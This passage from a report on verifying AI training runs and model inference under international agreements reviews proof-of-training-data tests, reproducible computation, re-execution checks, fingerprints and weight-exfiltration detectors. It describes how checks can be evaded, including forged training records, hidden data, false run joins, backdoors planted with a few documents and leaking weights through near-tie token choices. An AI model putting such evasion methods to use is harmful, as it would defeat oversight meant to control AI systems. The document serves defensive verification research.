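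Even if the cost condition held, it would be too weak for an agreement between states. A thief who claims to have trained a stolen model wants to avoid the cost of training, but a state that conceals a training run has already paid for it and might be willing to pay the same again for a convincing false record.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set a stricter standard. The Prover should be unable to find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same final weights, even with plenty of time and more computation than the original run used. They call a record that meets this standard a proof of training data. Baker and colleagues point out that compute accounting, which checks that declared workloads add up to all the computation the known chips performed, would help by leaving the Prover little computation for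 forgery.

### Fixing the starting weights and the data order

To meet the stricter standard, Choi and colleagues take two choices away from the Prover: the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a single number, the seed, which the Prover has to calculate from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, and r is a number the Prover picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators then turn the seed into starting weights and a data order. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, so the new starting weights and data order are unrelated to the old ones.

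Deriving the random seed from hashes of the training data prevents forgeries that depend on carefully chosen data. The Prover has to settle on the data before it knows the order, so it cannot know what the weights will be when training reaches a particular document. The Verifier can recalculate the seed from the hashes alone and compare the weights that the seed produces with the first checkpoint.

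Choi and colleagues give an informal argument, not a proof, that finding a seed that leads to a chosen final model would take an impractical number of attempts. They note that the argument fails for some simple models.

### Testing what the model has just memorised

The Verifier still has to confirm that the Prover followed the prescribed order, and re-running everything to find out would cost as much as the training. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test in a side effect of training. For a while, a model does slightly better on data it has just seen than on similar data it has never seen. They define the memorisation of a data point as

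average loss on held-out data − loss on that data point

The Prover must leave the last data points in the prescribed order out of training. If the loss on these held-out points averages 3.00 and the loss on a document is 2.90, the memorisation of that document is 0.10. On average, memorisation peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that contained the data, then declined.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (weights), on about 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments). They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, in versions with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models. In the smallest model, it was weak towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

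To test the order, the Verifier takes a sample of points from a segment and counts how many had a larger increase in memorisation during that segment than the typical training point. If the Prover used a different order, about half of the sample will show a larger increase, and the probability that at least 65 out of 100 points will is about 0.2 percent.

The same measurements can reveal removed data, meaning data the Prover claims to have trained on but did not. This matters under an agreement because overstating one job frees chip time for a secret one. The Verifier finds the memorisation gain that a tenth of held-out points fall below. Few of the points the model trained on should fall below that level, but missing points would behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them would. If 1 percent of a segment's points fall below the level, then at most 10 percent of the segment is missing,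 and if 6 percent do, up to 60 percent could be missing.

Choi and colleagues removed 5, 50 or 95 percent of a GPT-2 training segment and sampled 1 percent of the data. The test consistently distinguished all three cases from an honest segment. It also gave low readings on honest segments of the two larger Pythia models, but not on the smallest. The result is an upper limit on how much is missing, so a high reading is only a reason to re-run the segment.

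Hidden extra data are harder to detect, because the Verifier cannot run the memorisation test on data it does not have. Choi and colleagues added hidden data to a single GPT-2 segment, either 50 percent more of the same kind of text or 5 percent more data consisting of computer code. In both cases the weights moved suspiciously far, and re-running the segment exposed the addition. With the smallest Pythia model, re-running exposed an addition of about 3 percent. A modest amount of extra data in only a few segments could still escape detection, because nothing would lead the Verifier to re-run those segments.

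### Cheap tests on every segment

Random re-runs are also a poor way to find a false join, where the Prover presents parts of two training runs as one. The undeclared training is the omitted early part of the second run, and only the join looks wrong. With one false join among 10,000 segments, 60 random re-runs would almost always miss it, and the Verifier would have to re-run 9,500 segments for a 95 percent chance of finding it. A test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment avoids this problem. When Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the model after it showed no trace of the data it had supposedly seen earlier.

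They combine the tests as follows:

1. The Verifier recalculates the seed and checks the starting weights.
2. For every segment, it uses a 1 percent sample to test the data order and look for missing data.
3. For every segment, it also checks that the loss on held-out data changes smoothly and that the weights did not move unusually far.
4. It re-runs every segment that looks suspicious, along with some that it picks at random.

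The Verifier picks some segments at random because a Prover could add hidden data to every segment, and then no segment would stand out. To measure the error in a re-run, the Verifier divides the distance between its result and the Prover's checkpoint by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the re-run ended 0.2 units from the checkpoint, the error is 2 percent.

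The low-compute tests add about 1.3 percent to the compute used for training. For each sampled point, the Verifier calculates four losses, two for the point itself and two for comparison points. Each loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step, so sampling 1 percent of points adds four thirds of 1 percent. If the tests wrongly flagged one honest segment in a hundred, re-running those segments would add another 1 percent.

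Choi and colleagues showed that these tests catch the published forgeries of proof-of-learning records, but they expect new forgeries to appear. The tests cannot detect very small additions to the training data, such as a handful of documents that plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), or tiny direct changes to the weights. The researchers also assumed a Verifier that both sides trust with the data and weights. In practice, the Prover might hand over only hashes and supply the rest inside a trusted cluster.

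Baker and colleagues also warn that the declared code may itself be dishonest. A re-run would match the record even if the code did something other than train the model. They suggest requiring the Prover to split its code into separate parts that calculate the loss, calculate the gradient and update the weights. The Verifier would connect the parts with its own software and prevent each from reading anything it doesn't need. It could also replace the gradient part with its own version and see whether the results change. The Verifier could then focus most of its remaining scrutiny on the part that calculates the loss, where the Prover could still hide something. Choi and colleagues did not test their defences against dishonest code, although Baker and colleagues think some of them might work.

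### Why honest re-runs give different numbers

A computer stores a decimal number to a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

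An AI chip adds up long lists of numbers by dividing them among many processing units that work at the same time. Types of chip differ in their memory and number of units, so the same program adds the same numbers in a different order on each type, which slightly changes the result. These differences grow during training because each step starts from the result of the one before.

Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. They used the same software and random seed, and settings that force each chip to repeat its own operations exactly. Runs on the same type of chip produced identical models, but runs on different types diverged. Jia and colleagues had less success with such settings in 2021. The settings cut the reproduction error by about 40 percent for ResNet-20 but did not reduce it for ResNet-50, and they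 lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

A Verifier can tolerate the differences. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, honest re-runs differed much less from each other than from re-runs of segments with hidden data. But any tolerance leaves the Prover room for small deviations. Exact agreement would remove that room and let the two sides compare short hashes instead of files of many gigabytes.

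### Recording how the Prover rounded

Srivastava and colleagues made results match exactly across chips by training with 64-bit numbers and rounding to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Their results differ only in the last few digits before rounding, so rounding usually removes the difference. This fails when the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip calculates 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

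The Prover therefore logs whether it rounded each result up or down, and the Verifier copies its choice. For results that are already very close to a rounded value, the log instead contains a mark that means "ignore". If the Prover has 2.0001 and the Verifier has 1.9999, both round to 2 without the log, but a Verifier that copied an instruction to round down would get 1.

With this method, every pairing of the three chip types produced identical models. The tests covered a full training run of ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, and a short additional training run of GPT-2, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as having 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the re-run took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as usual.

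Storage is the main drawback. The compressed log took up at least 91 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 18 megabytes for GPT-2. The GPT-2 log came to roughly 39 gigabytes over about 2,150 steps, which processed only 1.1 million tokens. If the log grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the 8.8-billion-token run by Choi and colleagues would need about 310 terabytes. Almost all of this would go unused, because the re-run had to correct its rounding only 20 to 25 times per step. The Prover still has to store everything because it cannot predict which entries the Verifier will need.

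A Prover might also try to influence the model by choosing how to round. Srivastava and colleagues consider this danger small because the Prover can only choose between models that the correct data and settings could have produced, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

### Fixing the order of additions

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a software library that prevents differences between chips' results by making every chip add numbers in the same order. A chip can still calculate different entries of a large table of results at the same time, but it has to add up the terms of each entry one after another. Most of the team works at Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of computers whose owners have no reason to trust each other.

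RepOps needs no rounding log, but it makes the chips slower. Arun and colleagues measured the extra time on Nvidia chips for a small language model, DistilBERT, and two sizes of Meta's Llama:

| Model | Chip | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
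| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The penalty is smallest for a large model on a chip with enough memory, which is encouraging for frontier models. However, RepOps works only when the whole program runs on a single chip. It also supports only 32-bit numbers, because chips follow a common standard less consistently for the 16-bit numbers that developers often use to save memory and computation. Arun and colleagues say the approach would also work at lower precision.

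### Letting a referee settle a disagreement

Once honest results match exactly, a disagreement means that somebody is wrong. Arun and colleagues use refereed re-execution to find out who. Two parties run the same training program, and a referee with very little computing power decides between them. Suppose the program has 8,000 steps and the two final models differ:

1. Each party sends the referee hashes of 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first one that differs.
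2. The parties repeat those 400 steps and send hashes for every 20 steps. The referee again finds the first difference.
3. They repeat those 20 steps and send a hash for each, which identifies the single step where they diverged.
4. They send hashes of every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation where they differ.
5. The referee checks which party used the right operation and the right inputs. If both did, it performs that one operation itself.

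With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the parties repeat less than 6 percent of the training, and each party needs a few hundred gigabytes of storage for an 8-billion-parameter model. With 100 checkpoints, they repeat about 1 percent and each needs a few terabytes. The final operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The referee accepts the correct result if at least one party is honest, and a wrong one otherwise. The method also requires a second party to carry out the whole training run. A company that rents computers can afford this, but a Verifier of runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could hardly do so.

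States could use the same narrowing procedure on a smaller scale. When a Verifier re-runs one segment and gets a different result, the Prover can accuse the Verifier of making a mistake or lying. The procedure would reduce the dispute to one operation, which a third state could check on an ordinary computer. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for a Verifier without the hardware to repeat a whole segment. The Prover would re-run the segment itself and save checkpoints at shorter intervals, until the pieces were small enough for the Verifier to check.

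### Why reinforcement learning breaks the fixed order

Fixing the data order as a defence depends on the Prover having its data before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing programs, and a scoring system rates the attempts. The training program updates the weights using the scored attempts, and the updated model makes the next set. There is therefore no complete dataset to hash at the start, and the Prover knows the current weights whenever it adds new data, which the fixed order is meant to prevent.

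Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol. They have a version for data that arrive in instalments, in which the Prover calculates a new seed for each instalment. This would suit a developer that collects new text every month, provided each instalment is large enough that the Prover cannot try different orders until it finds a convenient one. It does not solve the problem of data that the model itself generates.

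A Verifier can still re-run the updates if the Prover has stored the attempts and scores, but it cannot be sure that the model really made those attempts. Baker and colleagues think that verifying how the Prover generated the data might close this gap, but they do not work out a protocol. For synthetic data in general, they suggest that the Prover hand over the program that produced it. The Verifier could then load a checkpoint, repeat a sample of the attempts and compare the results. This would mean re-running inference as well as training, and the Prover would have to keep copies of any outside inputs, such as web pages or human ratings.

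Until someone solves this problem, the strength of the evidence will depend on how the developer trained the model. If a developer used 70 percent of a run's computation for training on a fixed collection of text and 30 percent for reinforcement learning, the full set of tests would cover only the 70 percent.

### From small models to frontier runs

The largest model in these four experimental studies is the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but Arun and colleagues used it only to measure how much RepOps slows a chip down, not to verify a training run. The memorisation test worked on checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. Srivastava and colleagues demonstrated exact agreement between different chips on models of up to 117 million parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 training run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a run of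 10²⁶ FLOP is about 15 million times larger.

Computation is probably not the main obstacle. If a Prover divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 segments, each would take 10²² FLOP, and a hundred H100s at full speed could repeat one in a little over a day. Testing 1 percent of the data in every segment would take the same chips about 155 days. Testing 0.1 percent would take about 15 days, and in the largest Pythia model the memorisation effect was still visible at that rate.

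A harder problem is that a hundred chips would divide the work differently from the ten thousand used in the original training. They would add numbers in a different order, both within each chip and when combining results from different chips. Arun et al. and Srivastava et al. both leave training across many chips to future work. A Verifier of a frontier run would therefore have to accept differences within some tolerance, and none of these studies measured how far apart two honest runs end up at that scale.

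## Checking which model a data centre is running

An agreement might ban new training runs but let states keep using models that have already passed its tests. The Verifier would then want to check that an approved model produced a data centre's answers. Re-execution works for this too. The Verifier takes a sample of the answers, runs its own copy of the approved model on the same requests and compares the results.

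Most research on this check has a commercial purpose. Customers who rent a model want to know they are getting the one they paid for, and developers want to detect tampering with their servers. A state trying to evade an agreement would be a more determined opponent than a cloud company cutting costs.

### The log, the sample and the re-run

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a system for a developer that suspects one of its own servers. Adapted to a Prover and a Verifier, it could work as follows:

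1. The Prover declares the model, software and settings it will use, and puts a copy of the weights in a trusted cluster.
2. For every request, the data centre logs the input, the output and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices the model makes while writing.
3. At regular intervals, the Prover gives the Verifier hashes of the records, so that it cannot change them later.
4. The Verifier picks records at random, and the Prover sends those records to the trusted cluster.
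5. The cluster checks the records against the hashes, runs the declared model on them and compares its output with the logged output.
6. The Verifier investigates any difference too large to be accidental.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody can predict or influence which records the Verifier will pick, and that the log is complete and shows any tampering. A developer can meet the second assumption by keeping the log on a separate machine that it trusts. Under an agreement, the Prover owns every machine in the building, so a complete log is much harder to guarantee.

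The re-run takes little computation. A model generates text one token at a time, with a pass through its weights for each. The Verifier already has the finished text, so it can feed in the whole text at once and see which token the model would have chosen at each position. Rinberg and colleagues put the speedup at 3 to 10 times. At the lower figure, checking one response in a thousand from a data centre with 10,000 chips would occupy only about three chips. Feeding in the finished text also keeps one mismatched token from affecting the rest of the comparison. If the Verifier generated its own answer from scratch, one different token would change everything after it.

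### Seeds and near-ties

At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A sampling program then picks one token, with some randomness. Many servers use the Gumbel-Max method, in which the seed generates a random number for each token and the program picks the token with the highest total:

total = logit + temperature × random number

The temperature is a setting that controls how much chance matters. At zero, the program always picks the token with the highest logit.

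Suppose the text so far is "The inspector opened the", the temperature is 1, and the logits are 5.00 for "door", 4.20 for "box" and 3.00 for "file". If the seed produces the random numbers 0.30, 1.40 and 0.10, the totals are 5.30, 5.60 and 3.10, and the program writes "box". A Verifier with the same seed gets the same random numbers. Its logits might be 5.02, 4.19 and 3.00 because of rounding, but "box" still has the highest total.

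Now suppose the random number for "door" is 0.59. The Prover's totals for "door" and "box" are 5.59 and 5.60, so it writes "box". The Verifier gets 5.61 and 5.59, so it expects "door". Both compute honestly and disagree only because the two totals are nearly tied.

The rounding differences have the same cause as in training, but on a busy server they also depend on how many requests a chip is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran the same request 1,000 times on a large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

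Even so, the seed leaves the Prover little freedom. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. The two sides would have to agree in advance how the data centre generates its seeds. Otherwise the Prover could try different seeds until the approved model appeared to have written the text the Prover wanted, at least for short answers.

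### How many tokens reveal a changed model

Karvonen and colleagues measure each disagreement by the gap between the Verifier's highest total and its total for the logged token. In the near-tie above, the gap is 0.02. If the logged token had been "file", the gap would have been 2.51, which rounding is unlikely to explain. Their test, Token-DiFR, limits the effect of extreme gaps and averages them over many tokens. The only extra work for the Prover is logging the seeds.

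The test was run on three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million output tokens for each set-up. One change tested was compression, which stores each of the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. A compressed model needs less hardware, so a Prover that logs the full model but runs the compressed one could use the chips it saves for secret training.

The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The scores count only thresholds that flag at most 1 percent of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

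| Change to the declared set-up | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

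The working memory, or KV cache, holds the model's intermediate results for the text so far. The Verifier could not detect the small temperature change when it had to accept several types of honest hardware. When both sides used the same chips and software, it could detect even this change from a few thousand tokens.

None of these set-ups used a different model. A different model would presumably be detected sooner than a compressed copy of the right one, because the compressed copy still produces mostly the same tokens.

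Knowing the seed also helps a Verifier catch a simple way of cheating. Without it, a Verifier could measure how likely the logged text was, on average, under the approved model. Karvonen and colleagues passed that test with a compressed model by adjusting its temperature until the average matched. Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the compression. The researchers did not try more elaborate evasion, which a state would have time to develop.

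The Verifier also has to decide how much noise to accept as honest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, one common software package differed from the reference about as much as 8-bit compression of the working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main set of honest results. A Prover would have an incentive to declare the noisiest set-up it could justify, because the noise would make small deviations harder to detect.

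### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A changed model often outputs the same tokens as the original, so comparing tokens can miss the change. The model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each token, differ even when the token is the same. Storing all the activations would take too much space, so the Prover logs a short fingerprint of them.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds the fingerprint from the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, taken once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs small values more. It encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The Verifier recalculates the activations and rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent (roughly, order of magnitude), or if the remaining digits differ too much.

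Honest runs stayed well below that limit, with at most 28 mismatches across different chips and software. Ong and colleagues then swapped one model for another, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2. At least 125 of the 128 values failed to match, so one fingerprint was enough to expose a different model. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, produced at least 67 mismatches. Making a fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model.

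Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes, but they chose their thresholds after looking at the errors in the same experiments. They found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slightly retrained models to be much harder to detect. This is a serious gap for an agreement, because an unapproved model could be an approved one with a little extra training.

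Karvonen and colleagues propose fingerprinting a model by multiplying its activations by a random matrix known to both sides, which reduces them to a few numbers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method detected 4-bit compression within 2 to 4 tokens and compression of the working memory within about 16 tokens. It took 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Unlike the token test, fingerprints can't show that the approved model wrote the text, only that it processed it. A Prover could use an unapproved model to write an answer, feed the answer through the approved model in one pass and log a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both tests where the stakes are high.

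Speculative decoding complicates both methods. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which makes inference two to three times as fast. TOPLOC cannot distinguish this from a small model generating all the text. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a version of the token test in which the server also logs whether it accepted each drafted token and the Verifier runs both models, but they have not tested it.

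### False alarms over months of checking

A false alarm rate of 1 percent is tolerable for a single check but not for thousands. Suppose a Prover sends one request in a thousand to an unapproved model. The Verifier needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those responses. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, those checks would produce about 30 false alarms. To catch rare violations, the Verifier needs a test that is almost never wrong about a single response. TOPLOC's wide margin suggests that such a test is possible for a completely different model, but not for a lightly retrained one.

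Detecting small deviations spread over many responses requires another approach, which researchers have developed mainly to stop the theft of model weights. A compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues ran four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and calculated how much a server could hide without choosing tokens that their test would flag. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 percent of the information in the outgoing text could carry a hidden message. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report a false alarm rate for this result of below 1 percent in their abstract and 0.01 percent in their list of contributions.

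The same limit would be useful in an agreement because it restricts what a secret program could disguise as answers and send out of a data centre. It also protects the Prover's weights, which gives companies a reason to install such a system before any treaty requires it. They could also use it to find faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the model from producing its most likely tokens.

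Rinberg and colleagues did not say how to combine suspicious tokens over time. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows that this matters because honest servers produce suspicious tokens too. On four models, honest servers disagreed with the re-run on 0.40 to 1.75 percent of tokens, so between 41 and 87 percent of responses contained at least one mismatch. An alarm triggered by the first token in the most suspicious category went off within 250 responses for at least 98 percent of honest streams. It also missed the simpler of the two attacks tested.

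Their alternative keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. After each response, the Verifier multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains a mismatch with a wide gap and 0 otherwise, q is an upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ sets how much each response changes the evidence. If q is 10 percent and λ is 2, a response with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and any other response multiplies it by 0.8. On an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. If half the responses contain such a mismatch, the evidence passes 200 after about 14 responses.

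The alarm goes off at 200. An honest server has at most a 0.5 percent chance of reaching that level, however long the monitoring lasts. The risk of estimating q too low adds at most another 0.5 percent, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. In practice, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues run seven versions, each with a different minimum gap, and average them.

The test caught the simpler attack in every simulated stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, with no false alarms. When the attacker knew the seeds and deviated only at near-ties, some attacks went undetected for 250 responses. These attacks leaked data too slowly to steal a large model quickly, but fast enough to steal a small secret.

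The guarantee holds only if the requests, the model and the servers stay the same as when the Verifier estimated q. If a data centre updates its software every month, the Verifier would need to estimate q again each time, using responses it has reason to believe are honest.

### Exactly repeatable inference

Exactly repeatable inference would prevent false alarms from differences that arise without cheating. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab has largely achieved this for a single type of chip. Its software performs additions in the same order however many requests the chip is handling. The Verifier would need the same type of chip and the same software in the trusted cluster.

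RepOps also works across different types of chip, but it made inference take at least 58 percent longer in tests by Arun and colleagues. With a 58 percent slowdown, a data centre that now serves its customers with 10,000 chips would need 15,800. It could not avoid this by using RepOps only for the checked responses, because it would not know in advance which ones the Verifier would pick.

Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary because companies mix chip types and write their own software. An agreement could instead require repeatable software. Such software runs more slowly, and whether states would accept it depends on how much of the slowdown engineers can remove.

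### From experiments to working data centres

Karvonen and colleagues also tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They sent each company 2,000 requests at temperature zero, which makes the seed unnecessary, and checked about 500,000 tokens per company. The results for Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with what they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with an older built-in instruction, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score is therefore a reason to ask questions, and the answers can settle the matter only if the declaration covers details such as the conversation format.

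A Verifier could send test requests in the same way, without seeing any customer's data. However, a Prover that recognised the test requests could answer them with the approved model and use another model for everyone else. The requests would also miss any chips that don't serve the public.

The start-up Amodo Design is working on a version of re-execution for outside auditors. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, its technique re-runs parts of a data centre's work to confirm that the facility is running an approved model and not training a new one. The article says the method cannot find training in hidden data centres and depends on the inspected party's goodwill. It gives no accuracy figures and describes no trial.

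The published experiments used models of at most 70 billion parameters. One of the larger ones, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. This raises a further difficulty because small rounding differences may change which parts it uses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found three to four times as many honest mismatches in the two mixture-of-experts models they tested as in the other two, but they caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things still to be built, and call for pilot programmes, for example through voluntary commitments by companies.

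### Users' conversations in the log

The Verifier cannot re-run a response without the request that led to it, and the requests contain medical questions, business plans and government work. The volume of text is also large. In one example, Rinberg and colleagues assume a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages, or 500 million messages a day.

Most of this text can stay with the Prover. The Verifier needs only the hashes, about 16 gigabytes a day at 32 bytes each. The Prover would have to add a random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise the Verifier could discover short messages by hashing likely guesses. The full text of the chosen records would go into the trusted cluster, which would report only whether they matched.

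How often the Verifier samples records determines how long the Prover has to store the rest. If the Verifier picks its records every day, the Prover can delete the others the next morning. If it picks them once a year, the Prover has to keep a year of conversations, including any that customers have asked it to delete. Daily sampling is better for privacy, but the Verifier can't go back to older records if a suspicion arises later.

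Some customers' conversations would still enter a facility that a foreign state helps to secure. The Prover could exclude sensitive customers, such as its armed forces, from the checks, but it could then run an unapproved model for those customers.

### Work that passes the check or never reaches it

Re-execution tests only what is in the log. A Prover with 10,000 chips could serve customers on 6,000 and train a new model on the other 4,000 without logging it, and every logged response would still match. To detect unlogged work, the Verifier needs compute accounting, backed by measurements of the chips' power use or data traffic.

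A correct log can also contain work that undermines a ban on training. An approved model could write the training data for a new one, and each response would pass the check because the approved model did write it. The new model could then be trained on that text in another building.

The check also cannot show whether anyone is using the model for harm. If an approved model helps someone plan a cyberattack, the re-run will reproduce its advice just as it would reproduce the answer to a harmless request. To enforce a rule on uses, the trusted cluster would have to examine the content of the sampled conversations, and the two states would have to agree on which subjects it should report. Foreign inspectors' software would then be judging the content of customers' messages, which is much more intrusive than confirming which model answered them.

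## Testing a secret model without revealing it

Confirming that a data centre runs an approved model is useful only if somebody has tested that model. An agreement might require that a new model not help with biological weapons, or that its training data exclude certain subjects. To check such a rule, the Verifier must run tests on weights, data and code that the Prover will not hand over. The Verifier must also keep its test questions secret from the Prover.

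A trusted cluster is meant to hold both sides' secrets during a test. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, develop the idea into a "neutral mutually verified data center". A third state or an international institution would run it, and the Prover and the Verifier would both inspect and monitor it. A test could go as follows:

1. While the Prover trains the model in its own data centre, the hardware there produces hashes of the code, the data and the checkpoints, and the Verifier receives the hashes.
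2. The Prover sends an encrypted copy of the model to the neutral data centre, and the Verifier sends its test.
3. Both sides read the software that will run the test and approve it.
4. The software compares the model with the earlier hashes, so the Prover cannot substitute a safer one.
5. It runs the test and gives both sides the result.
6. It erases the model and the test questions.

The first step requires hardware in the Prover's data centre that the Verifier trusts. This can be either chips with Confidential Computing, which run an agreed program on encrypted data, or devices that record network traffic.

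### Who supplies the machines and guards the building

Whichever side supplied the computers for the neutral data centre could rig them, the Prover to report a pass or the Verifier to copy the weights. Inspecting the chips cannot rule out tampering, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine them all without destroying the chip. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical. Taking a random sample apart would reveal widespread tampering, but a single altered chip might expose the secrets in the building.

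The two sides could use older, simpler chips that inspectors can examine, which would make the tests slower. They could manufacture advanced chips together, but chip companies and their governments would probably refuse to open their design and production processes to a rival. They could also enclose AI chips that nobody can vouch for in simpler hardware that both sides have checked. A rigged chip could still read the secret data, but it would have difficulty getting the data out. Harack and colleagues suggest recording network traffic with three devices, one each from the Prover, the Verifier and a third party. All three would hash the same data, and a mismatch would alert everyone.

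Both sides would have to agree before anything entered or left the building. Their inspectors would first compare the rooms, cabinets and cables with an agreed design. They would return when an operator replaced a part, at random times, and whenever one side demanded a visit. Between visits, cameras, microphones and vibration sensors could detect someone opening a cabinet without revealing what the chips were computing. Each side might also keep the ability to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without the other's consent if it feared an attack.

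The host country could still seize the building or study any signals that came out. Harack and colleagues therefore favour a host that is not closely aligned with either side. Having several facilities in different countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening closure.

The building could have no network connection, with couriers bringing the encrypted files and delivering the keys separately. However, the sensors that guard against tampering have to send signals to someone outside, and any outgoing signal could carry stolen data. Harack and colleagues leave open how both sides could monitor a fully isolated facility.

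### How much a test result gives away

Limiting the information that leaves the building where a model is tested reduces how much either side has to trust what happens inside. Harack and colleagues propose letting an assessor send out one bit per judgment, a yes or no. They suggest the signal could be as simple as a flag visible from far outside.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit. If a corrupted program used every result to leak part of the weights, and the Verifier ran a thousand tests a year, copying the model would take 16 billion years. A score from 0 to 100 carries up to 6.7 bits. Releasing the model's full answers to 1,000 questions, at two kilobytes each, would reveal 16 million bits, equal to a millionth of the size of the weights.

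The smaller a secret is, the fewer answers the Verifier needs to learn it. If the Verifier knows that a model has between 100 billion and 10 trillion parameters, nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions would reveal the number to within about 1 percent. Harack and colleagues warn of a similar danger if the two sides compared secret data about a power grid, because the Verifier could choose inputs whose answers revealed where the largest loads were. The Prover therefore has to examine the questions in each test as well as the number of bits it returns.

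The results could also help the Prover cheat. If a test wrongly passes a dangerous model one time in ten, a Prover that submits 20 slightly different versions has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the errors are independent. An agreement would have to limit resubmissions or give the Verifier new questions for each one.

The training hardware could encrypt the finished weights with two keys, one from each side, to keep the Prover from using the model before the test. The Verifier would hand over its key only after the model passed. The Prover could then use the model without the Verifier ever having seen the weights. Having already paid for the training, the Prover would have a strong reason to answer questions quickly. But if the agreement collapsed during the test, the Prover would lose the model and have to train it again.

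### Assumptions, cost and timescale

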